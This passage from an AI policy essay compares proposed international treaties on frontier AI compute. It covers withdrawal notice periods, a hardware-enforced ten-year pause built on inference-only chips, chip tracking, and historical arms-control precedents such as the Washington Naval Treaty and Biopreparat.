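If construction (B) takes four months, and the members take one month to notice and another to decide, the notice period must be shorter than two months. A four-month notice period would be short enough only if construction took more than six months. If construction took twelve months, the notice period could be almost ten months.

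The scenario also begins after the outsider has acquired its chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can expand and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Members who tracked chip sales would probably notice the outsider's plans long before it started construction, and could then accept a longer notice period. Finke says he assumes no such warning and that reliable monitoring could change the answer.

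His calculation covers only the state that wants to leave, while the remaining members would want as much warning as possible. The calculation also depends on a high cap, roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a leading training run. Under the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, a non-party with 10,000 chips in an existing building could reach the cap in three days, so construction times would be irrelevant.

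Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Treaty. But that treaty is a poor precedent for omitting the clause, because it had one and Japan used it. Finke also warns that members who feel too tightly bound are more likely to cheat, which is a better argument for keeping the clause.

Finke's terms would be least effective against a secret program like Biopreparat. He assumes that governments comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a government that expects to keep its violation secret doesn't expect its reputation to suffer. He leaves the question of how to verify the cap to other researchers, so his exit terms would have to be part of an agreement with strong inspections.

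### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause enforced through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told the science magazine Nautilus that these chips would restrict some operations that training requires. They could run existing models efficiently, and designers could make them run only approved ones. Governments would register the older chips, check that nobody was training on them and gradually retire them.

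Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, argue that this is feasible because so few suppliers matter. Moving one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the machines' mirrors.

The hardwired pause deals with growing compute better than the other two proposals. Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue, so a member that broke out in the tenth year would have far more chips than one that broke out in the first. Under the hardwired pause, it would have fewer chips that could train a model. The ABM Treaty's limits on large radars relied on the same idea.

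*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, so a secret program like Biopreparat would have to use old ones. William Fithian, another of the researchers, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that a violator would have to hide that many chips while pretending to use them for something else. The estimate in the earlier discussion of detection implies that about a million leading chips might remain untraced, enough for ten training runs of that size if one government could collect them.

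Fithian points out that companies leave extensive records when they buy chips, since they want the tax deductions. Those records would help a government find chips that its own companies had failed to register, but they wouldn't help other countries if the government itself was cheating, because it also runs the tax office.

Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a violator needed. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, about 400 chips could repeat the Astra run after five years. That would only reproduce a model the world already had, but going ten times further would take only about 4,000 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably. A shortage of chips for experiments should slow these gains, and Eichengreen and colleagues accept that how long the pause could last depends on how fast algorithms improve.

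If the older chips were gone, a country that announced its withdrawal, as Japan did from the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, could not race until it had restarted production. That might take less time than building new factories, since a plant that makes inference-only chips could presumably return to the older designs. The delay would be longer for China, which still depends on foreign suppliers for parts of its chip industry, than for the United States, which could get most of what it needed from friendly countries. Chinese officials might see this as a new version of the naval ratio, although China's hold on refined rare earths would give them something to bargain with.

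An outsider would struggle to grow under these terms, because it could not buy the chips or easily make them. The main exception is a new way of making AI chips without huge factories, which *The Closing Window* treats as speculative. China would be a different kind of outsider. Holliday said the full ten-year plan assumes that both the United States and China want a pause, although the United States might stop alone for a time to encourage China to join.

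In the English version of their article, in Mint, the three researchers concede that leaders may lack the patience for a long pause and that the companies with the best models could become privileged monopolists. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid such monopolies, among other dangers. Monopoly would also change who wants to defect, because a company whose competitors could no longer train a rival model would have good reason to keep the limits, whereas Japan's admirals wanted theirs to end. Since American companies own most of the leading models, this could make a pause more popular with industry in the United States and more resented in China.
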